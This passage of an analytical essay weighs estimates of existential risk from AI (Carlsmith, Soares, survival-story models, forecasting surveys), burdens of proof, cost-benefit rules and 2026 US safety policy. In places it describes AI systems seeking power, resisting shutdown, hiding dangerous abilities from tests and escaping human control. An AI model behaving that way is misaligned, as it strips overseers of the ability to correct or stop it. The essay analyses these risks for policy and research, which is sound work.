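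Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need w to be zero, or too small to matter, for nearly every superintelligence anyone might build, while their critics need only a reasonable chance that w is large enough to matter. Because sparing people could take so few resources, this assumption seems to be one of the weaker parts of the case for certain extinction. It matters less to the case for existential catastrophe, which does not require anyone to die.

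### Multiplying six premises

If neither inference settles the matter, we can try to estimate the overall risk by breaking it into steps. Carlsmith does this for one kind of pathway, in which AI systems seek power in ways that nobody intended. His premises are about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science or persuasion, that make plans in pursuit of objectives, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.

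| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
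| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The middle column contains conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the chance of B on the assumption that A is true, and the chance that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

So the 40% for the fifth premise is Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that humanity loses power given that the world has already suffered more than a trillion dollars of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. The danger would be obvious by then, and people would have strong reasons to recall products, pass laws and agree on bans. He thinks they might succeed, as countries have in limiting nuclear weapons and human cloning, or might fail because cautious companies would lose ground to reckless ones.

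Carlsmith published the figure of about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, but did not update the probabilities he had published for the six premises. A reader who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other four probabilities gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%. Carlsmith calls his estimates unstable. With low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

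His result is the probability that people permanently lose power, which they might survive, so it is not a probability of extinction. It leaves out misuse and any disaster that does not involve power-seeking. He regards it as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen when one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive.

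### Too many steps

Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks it is far higher. Carlsmith also gives a version with three steps: people can build the systems, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and the dangerous ones disempower humanity. Carlsmith assigns these steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, for an overall risk of about 5%. Soares assigns them 85%, 95% and 95%, for an overall risk of 77%.

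Soares argues that part of the gap comes from what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to seem reasonable avoids extreme probabilities and gives each uncertain step something like 50%. The answer is then 12.5% with three steps and about 1.6% with six, whatever the subject. Soares noticed the effect in himself when he gave quick estimates for all six of Carlsmith's premises and his total fell from 77% to 69%.

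People can also fail to take the word "if" seriously. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pessimists understand AI well, in which case each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. If they are wrong, each step has a 30% chance (all these numbers are invented). Before anything happens, the probability of any one step is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 43%. Multiplying three of these gives 8%. But the correct answer is

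0.2 × 0.95³ + 0.8 × 0.3³ ≈ 19%

The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence that the pessimists are right. After two steps, the chance that they understand AI well rises from 20% to about 71%, and the chance of the third step rises from 43% to about 76%. Using 43% for the third step ignores the evidence from the first two.

Carlsmith's precautions included rewording his premises as reasons for hope instead of doom. Soares objects that this does not change the structure, because humanity still survives if any one of the hopeful statements is true. He suggests also writing down what survival requires. For instance, we might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be easy, and competent researchers who take it seriously. At 50%, 75% and 60%, these give only a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offers these figures as an illustration, not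 as his own estimate.)

Carlsmith replies that the list is too strict. Humanity might survive with only 15 years to prepare, or with mediocre researchers and an easy problem, so the calculation has to include the chance of surviving when a condition fails. He also points out that some predictions do require many things to happen, and that multiplying the probabilities is not a fallacy in those cases. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

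Both are partly right. Giving every step a moderate probability makes the final estimate too low, but splitting the argument into steps does not do so by itself. A sensible check is to estimate the same risk with different numbers of steps, and to work out the probability of survival as well as of catastrophe. If the answers differ greatly, as they would for many people, they depend on the method as much as on the risk. Soares's answers differ by only 8 percentage points, so the choice between three steps and six explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard it is to build a safe system and how likely a dangerous one is to prevail.

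### Multiplying four failures

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity could survive. They describe four:

- technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
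- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries.

Humanity survives if any of the four stories succeeds, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiplied by the chance that a ban fails if there is no plateau, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%.

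The result is very sensitive to the inputs. An optimist who gives every story 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives every story 10% gets about 66%. They differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on the total. Someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% should get a total between 32% and 81%. (The preprint gives 24% as the lower end, which seems to be a slip, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32.)

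Cappelen and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to give every survival story a 90% chance. A technical plateau would have to last despite heavy investment and AI systems that help improve AI. A ban would need worldwide cooperation, even though each country could gain by continuing development. Alignment would have to succeed despite conflicts between people and AI over resources and over people's attempts to control the AI. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and it would have to work for thousands of years, so even a small yearly risk would add up unless it kept falling. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would keep falling, because new AI abilities would repeatedly create dangerous periods before safety methods caught up. However, a society that had survived several such periods might get much better at handling them.

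They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident in one plateau or the other must still be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to bring the risk down to 5%. This is a useful way to question an optimist, but it is still subject to the multiple-stage fallacy because destruction requires every survival story to fail. Adding a fifth story at 50% would halve the risk to 2.5%.

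Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to slices of Swiss cheese, which protect us unless the holes line up. Fierce competition between companies could make holes in several slices at once by defeating a ban, rushing alignment work and weakening oversight. If a ban has already failed, competition is probably fiercer than average, so the conditional probability that alignment succeeds should be lower than if we knew nothing about the ban.

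In a published reply, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh argues that the model overlooks Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, which she calls aggregative risk. The model treats humanity as safe once any survival story comes true. But a technical plateau, one of those stories, would stop only the development of extremely powerful AI. Less powerful systems could still spread through banks, armies and governments, gradually weakening them until a shock they would once have survived made them collapse together. Vredenburgh compares this to the financial crisis. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades without obvious harm, until a triggering event exposed how fragile they had become.

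To include this possibility, let D be the chance that all four stories fail and q the chance of an aggregative catastrophe when at least one succeeds:

P(catastrophe) = D + (1 − D) × q

If D is 6.25% and q is 4% (an invented figure), the total risk is 10%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that a technical plateau, as they define it, already rules out any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. But if their definition covers fragile institutions as well as powerful machines, a plateau is harder to reach and should be given a lower probability. Either way, the risk rises unless q is negligible, which depends on whether the survivors of a collapse could rebuild. The accumulative hypothesis doesn't explain why they could not.

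Carlsmith's 5% and Cappelen and colleagues' 6.25% measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean they support each other. Carlsmith's figure is for permanent loss of human power by 2070 through power-seeking AI. The 6.25% is an example, not a forecast, and covers a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI rules but leaves people largely free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably count.

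### What the forecasts measure

The same confusion affects surveys and public statements. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is useful because its participants forecast extinction separately from wider catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave much lower probabilities than its AI experts.

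| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts (median) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Tournament AI experts (median) | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| Carlsmith | Permanent loss of power to AI | 2070 | About 5%, later over 10% |
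| Soares | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 2070 | At least 77% |
| Amodei | Things go "really really badly" | None given | 25% |

The experts in the tournament thought a catastrophe that leaves survivors was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Neither outcome includes a loss of control in which nobody dies, so the tournament has no estimate directly comparable to Carlsmith's. It also predates ChatGPT, and its participants might answer differently now.

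In 2025, Understanding AI reported Amodei's more recent figure, shortly after he had described himself as relatively optimistic. His 25% is the chance of things going "really really badly", which could include a dictatorship, a war or mass unemployment, though people sometimes quote it as the chance of extinction. As the head of an AI company, he is not a disinterested observer, but he also has no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of his own product.

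The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. There are no past extinctions by AI to learn from, and no comparable theory of AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. Nobody can check how good that judgement is for an event that has never happened, and a forecaster's good record on elections or wars may not carry over to it.

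Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to decide between the tournament groups. If AI has killed everyone by then, nobody will be able to compare the forecasts. If humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1, because they gave survival a probability of at least 99.6% and the experts gave it about 97%.

Carlsmith accepts much of this but still prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk". He argues that anyone who tries to influence the future is already betting on what will happen, and a number at least lets other people see the bet and disagree with it. In his exchange with Soares, for example, their totals were 5% and 77%. Breaking these into steps shows that the two agree fairly closely about whether people can build the dangerous systems but disagree sharply about whether safe ones are much harder to build. This gives researchers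 a specific question to look for evidence about, which the totals alone do not.

The numbers can therefore help people find where they disagree, but the numbers are too imprecise to settle the disagreement. They are a poor basis for any rule that depends on a small difference in risk. Carlsmith says that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so a law that took effect when the risk passed 5% might or might not apply, depending on when he made the estimate.

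## Deciding who must prove what

If nobody can tell whether the risk is 1% or 10%, people argue about who must supply the evidence. Sceptics ask those who fear AI to prove it is dangerous, and those who fear it ask AI companies to prove it is safe. Both sides call this the burden of proof, but they often mean different burdens, so both demands can be reasonable at once.

In an argument, the burden of proof falls on whoever makes a claim, and nobody else has to believe it if they can't support it. In a decision, the burden concerns what to do while the evidence is incomplete, when doing nothing is also a choice. In law, the burden determines whether a company has to show that its system is safe before it goes ahead, or a regulator has to show that the system is dangerous before stopping it.

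Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas that helps to separate these. Emergency rooms treat many harmless chest pains as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. A doctor who keeps a patient in overnight isn't claiming that he is having a heart attack. She couldn't prove that he is, but she is still right to keep him in. Similarly, an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent.

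Price concludes that when one error would do more harm than the opposite error, the two sides should carry different burdens of proof. His slogan is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more damage something could do, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously. He criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price's argument is a good one about how to make decisions, but the size of a catastrophe doesn't make it more likely, so people who predict one still carry the full burden of proof for that prediction.

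### Who has to support a claim

Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% and someone who puts it at 0.01% are both claiming to know a great deal. Each has to rule out nearly every way the opposite outcome could happen. Refuting one does not prove the other right. For example, if the chess comparison fails to show that a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, the risk could still be 30%.

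A person who says "I don't know" has much less to defend. But they can't behave as if the risk were zero, because that would assume something they have said they don't know.

The investor Marc Andreessen asked in 2023 what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. That is a fair question for anyone who is certain of doom, and also for anyone who is certain that people will stay in control, since that is a forecast too. LeCun has argued that before we worry about controlling systems much smarter than ourselves, we need at least a hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. His objection is less convincing now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face created a real control problem whether or not they were smarter than a cat.

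Evidence that the danger is far off can go out of date quickly. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that people would eventually have to deal with existential risk, but called the prospect of superintelligence remote, partly because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, companies' use of AI to build new AI had gone far enough that California's government proposed limits on it.

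Sceptics can usually criticise one story of destruction after another as speculative. Cappelen and colleagues start from survival stories instead, which puts the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. They suggest that the sceptics' explanations may be just as speculative.

Asking "how will we survive?" works against anyone who says the risk is negligible, because they must be relying on at least one survival story. It is less fair to someone who says only that the case for doom is unproven. The question can also suggest that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, which is part of the dispute. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave open how that destruction would happen, so a sceptic can reasonably ask them for some of that detail in return.

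### Whether science could settle it

Andreessen demands a test, but nobody should test directly whether AI would cause human extinction, and even indirect experiments may require building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real. The alternative is to study a mathematical model. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what such a model would have to contain.

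The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. It is named after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, it might not matter in practice, because perhaps no real system could pursue a goal to that extreme.

They explain their method with a story in which Alice points her rocket straight at the Moon. Bob tells her it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still could be rigorous but would be useless for testing Bob's objection.

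The argument for extinction that they examine resembles the one about the fertiliser system: a powerful system with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings until nobody survives, and restrictions fail to stop it. To test every step, a model needs at least these features:

- The things people care about, such as being alive, are made up of simpler parts. A model with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" has already assumed the difficulty away.
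- The system can alter or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcome in the model represents extinction.
- There is a way round restrictions. The system might influence other agents, copy itself, break a barrier that is part of its surroundings, or do something its designer didn't foresee.

The model should also be a genuine attempt at accuracy, and experts should be able to find the best strategy for a given goal and prove that it is best. The real world has all of these features except the provable best strategy, but models that people can solve tend to lack several of the others. The shutdown model with four end states, for example, can show that staying on is usually the best policy within it, but it has no bearing on whether anyone would die, because it contains no people and nothing to dismantle.

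Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect a risk of extinction from AI, even if the risk is real. They haven't proved that every adequate model would be too complicated to solve, and they suggest that researchers could split the question into parts and study each separately. But if they are right, the lack of a demonstration is poor evidence for either side, because current methods would find nothing whether or not the risk is real.

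A sceptic can't fairly demand an extinction as proof, nor can a pessimist demand a guarantee that no AI system will ever escape control. They can ask each other for evidence on narrower questions, such as whether trained systems choose actions to bring about distant outcomes, or whether people can switch off a system that has a reason to resist. Both should be able to name a result that would change their minds.

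Results of this kind have unequal weight. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, point out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, because a model that lacked the ability in the test may show it in a slightly different setting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. A dangerous system would pass a certain test half the time and a harmless one would pass it 95% of the time (the numbers are invented). If the system fails, the chance that it is dangerous rises to

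(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53%

If it passes, the chance falls only to about 5.5%. Four passes in a row would bring it below 1% if the tests were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, since a system that hid something from one test would be likely to hide it from the others.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

People have to decide what to do long before such tests are conclusive. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of some protective measure and e the share of the risk that the measure removes. On average the measure prevents a loss of p × e × L, so it is worth its cost when

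p × e × L > C

Suppose the measure costs 1 unit, the catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and the measure halves the risk, so e is 0.5. Then p must exceed 1 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.002, or 0.2%, so someone who is 99% sure that the catastrophe will never happen could still support the measure.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Measure | C | e | L | Worth it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
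| Starting case | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Ten times as expensive | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Removes a twentieth of the risk | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Fifty times as expensive | 50 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Loss ten times as large | 1 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| Removes a thousandth of the risk | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | Never |

In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. With these invented costs, both groups should support the measure in the starting case, and neither should support the one that costs fifty times as much. They would disagree only about the measures with a threshold of 2%. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of eight can therefore agree about many policies, and when they don't, the cost and effectiveness of the policy may matter as much as the risk.

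The rule requires a number for the loss of humanity, but people disagree about whether to count only those alive now or also everyone who might have lived later. It also assumes that the measure does no harm of its own. If a halt at careful companies merely let a reckless one take the lead, e could be negative, and the measure would not be worth taking even if it were free.

#### Whether to halt

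In his article for Scientific American, Vermeer asks whether the possibility of extinction means we should follow the precautionary principle and shut down AI development. He answers that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI, and that they do care. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic monitoring and fund AI safety research.

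Vermeer is right to count the benefits, which belong in C. But his "only if" is too strong. Someone could value AI's benefits highly and still support a halt if they thought the risk was high enough. A temporary halt would also delay most of the benefits rather than destroy them, although anyone who died in the meantime of a disease AI could have helped cure would never receive them. His alternatives are attractive because they cost little and would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

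Under a weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for putting off a cheap and effective measure. This is consistent with the decision rule. A strong version forbids anything that might be catastrophic until someone has shown that it is safe. Taken literally, the strong version might also forbid stopping AI, because that could deprive us of the means of surviving some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic.

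Between halting now and carrying on, there is a middle option. Bengio and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take specific safety measures if their systems turn out to have specific dangerous abilities. Suppose a halt costs 50 units, as in the fourth row of the table, but a company promises to halt only if a test finds such an ability. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected cost falls from 50 to 5. The test will miss some dangerous systems, so suppose e also falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The threshold is then 5 / (0.4 × 1,000) = 1.25% instead of 10%. This may be why a conditional promise appeals to people who could never agree on an immediate halt. The promise works only if the warning comes in time and the company keeps its word.

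Money and attention are also limited, so a measure can pass the test above and still be a worse use of them than something else. Brookings argued that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Price replies that focusing on only one kind of risk handicaps us, since the same institutions have to govern both. That is a reason to work on both, but it doesn't settle how much effort each should get.

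#### Pascal's mugging

A formula that multiplies a probability by a loss can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. In a thought experiment that Yudkowsky devised and Bostrom later turned into a dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet. He promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks the reward is, the mugger can raise it until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

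Critics suspect that the argument for AI safety works the same way. If L includes every person who might ever live, it could be 10¹⁵ times the cost of a measure. With e at 0.5, the measure is then worth taking if p exceeds two in a million billion. Nobody can tell a probability that small from zero, and it is just as easy to imagine an equally small chance that the measure itself causes the disaster.

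The usual reply is that the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny. The starting case needs a risk of only 0.2% and a loss of only 1,000 times the cost. Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management put the chance of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody would call it Pascal's mugging if an engineer wanted to delay a launch over a 1% risk.

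The reply succeeds only if evidence about AI supports the probability. A forecaster who says 1% because a lower number would feel arrogant has not given us a reason to spend money. Even when p is not tiny, the share of the risk that an action removes can be. If the risk is 5% and a particular donation would remove a billionth of it, the catastrophe would have to be more than 20 billion times as bad as losing the donation for the rule to favour giving. Such a donation is much closer to the mugger's offer than the 5% risk itself is. Laws and industry standards are easier to justify, because they could plausibly change the risk by a noticeable amount.

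### Asking developers to show safety

In law, the burden of proof often depends on the industry. *Affirmative safety (2024)* argues that AI should follow high-risk industries with mature risk management, where the developer or manufacturer has to show that its activities keep risks below an acceptable level. Placing the burden on developers doesn't require believing that a particular product is dangerous. A drug company, for example, has to test a new medicine even if everyone expects it to be harmless.

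Bengio and colleagues make the same proposal for the most powerful AI systems, which they say we cannot treat as "safe unless proven unsafe". Tests miss too much, and governments may not be able to build the expertise to find every danger. Developers know their own systems best, so they should produce safety cases, as companies already do for aircraft, medical devices and defence software. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks stay within set limits, and it rests on claims that evidence could refute. Governments would set the limits, employ experts to check the arguments and hold developers liable for false claims.

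A safety case for the fertiliser system might include the claim that engineers can close its valves by hand within ten minutes, even if the system tries to stop them. The company would support this claim with trials in which the system had a reason to resist, and one failed trial would refute it. A vague promise that the system respects human life would not count, because nobody could say what would show it to be false.

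It is hard to decide where to set the limit. Price suggests commercial aviation, which he says has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude guide to the most risk we should accept from AI that threatens the species. No developer could now show that a superintelligence had less than a one in 10 million chance of killing everyone, for much the same reasons that Kovarik and colleagues give. A limit that strict would amount to a ban on such systems, and a much looser one might allow a system that nobody understood. The problem is easier for less capable systems. It is easy to argue that a program is safe if it can't write working code or control machinery, and Bengio and colleagues think this makes safety cases acceptable even to people who disagree about how powerful AI will become.

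The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, went further in October 2025. Its statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. This is a stricter requirement than a safety case, because one company with good evidence could not meet it. Experts who disagree as deeply as Hinton and LeCun may not reach a consensus for decades, and a ban might prevent some of the experiments that would help them do so. Supporters can answer that researchers could still learn a lot from weaker systems. Public support is a separate matter from evidence, because people might refuse to accept a small risk of extinction even after scientists had measured it exactly, and it is hard to see why a company should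 be entitled to impose that risk on them.

### Promises and laws in late 2026

Some companies had voluntarily accepted part of this burden. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

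The decision rule offers the best defence of this change. If rivals carry on, one company's pause may remove only 1% of the risk. With C at 1 and L at 1,000, the threshold for pausing is then 10%, compared with 0.2% for a measure that halves the risk. But every company can reason this way, and if they all do, none pauses. The same calculation therefore supports rules that bind all of them, because such rules would have a much larger e. It also suggests that a voluntary pledge is least reliable when competition is fierce, just when people would most want to rely on it.

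The American federal government has mostly left the matter to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee everything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company that concludes its controls are adequate doesn't have to convince anyone with the power to stop it. The federal position could still change. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new government task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

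Several states have gone further. The table shows the main rules as they stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
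| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and checks, an outside evaluator, a board committee |
| California's November proposals | Not law | Meet state standards and prove it; obey emergency shutdown orders |

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind California's current law, SB 53. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that later laws can be based on better information. This is a sensible response to ignorance if the early failures are small, but it would be a poor one if the first serious failure were irreversible.

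New York's law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These fines are small for the developers it covers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Illinois also requires audits, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes as checks on compliance. An auditor can confirm that a company followed the rules without showing that its system is safe. As these accounts describe them, none of the three state laws requires a company to show that a model's risk is acceptable before training or releasing it.

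The largest change since October is in California. On 18 November the state government recommended mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan and explains that companies would have to prove to licensed evaluators that they were complying with the rules. If they couldn't, a court could forbid further development of the model until they did.

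The burden of proof would shift to the state for an emergency shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This division makes sense because routine checks cost a company relatively little, while a mistaken shutdown could cut off a service that hospitals or banks depend on. It would be less reassuring if the danger came with little warning, because compelling evidence that a system is about to escape control may not exist until it has escaped.

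The plan would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so under the current deadline a company could report a similar attack long after it ended.

The evaluators need to be independent for any of this to work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told state senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, so that the companies keep working with them. The plan suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. According to Wiblin, there also aren't enough qualified evaluators yet to examine every leading company in depth.

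None of the November proposals is law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act in January, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI that designs its successors when he welcomed the report. A law that legislators pass in 2027 will not take effect until January 2028 unless they use a special session or find a two-thirds majority for an urgent measure.
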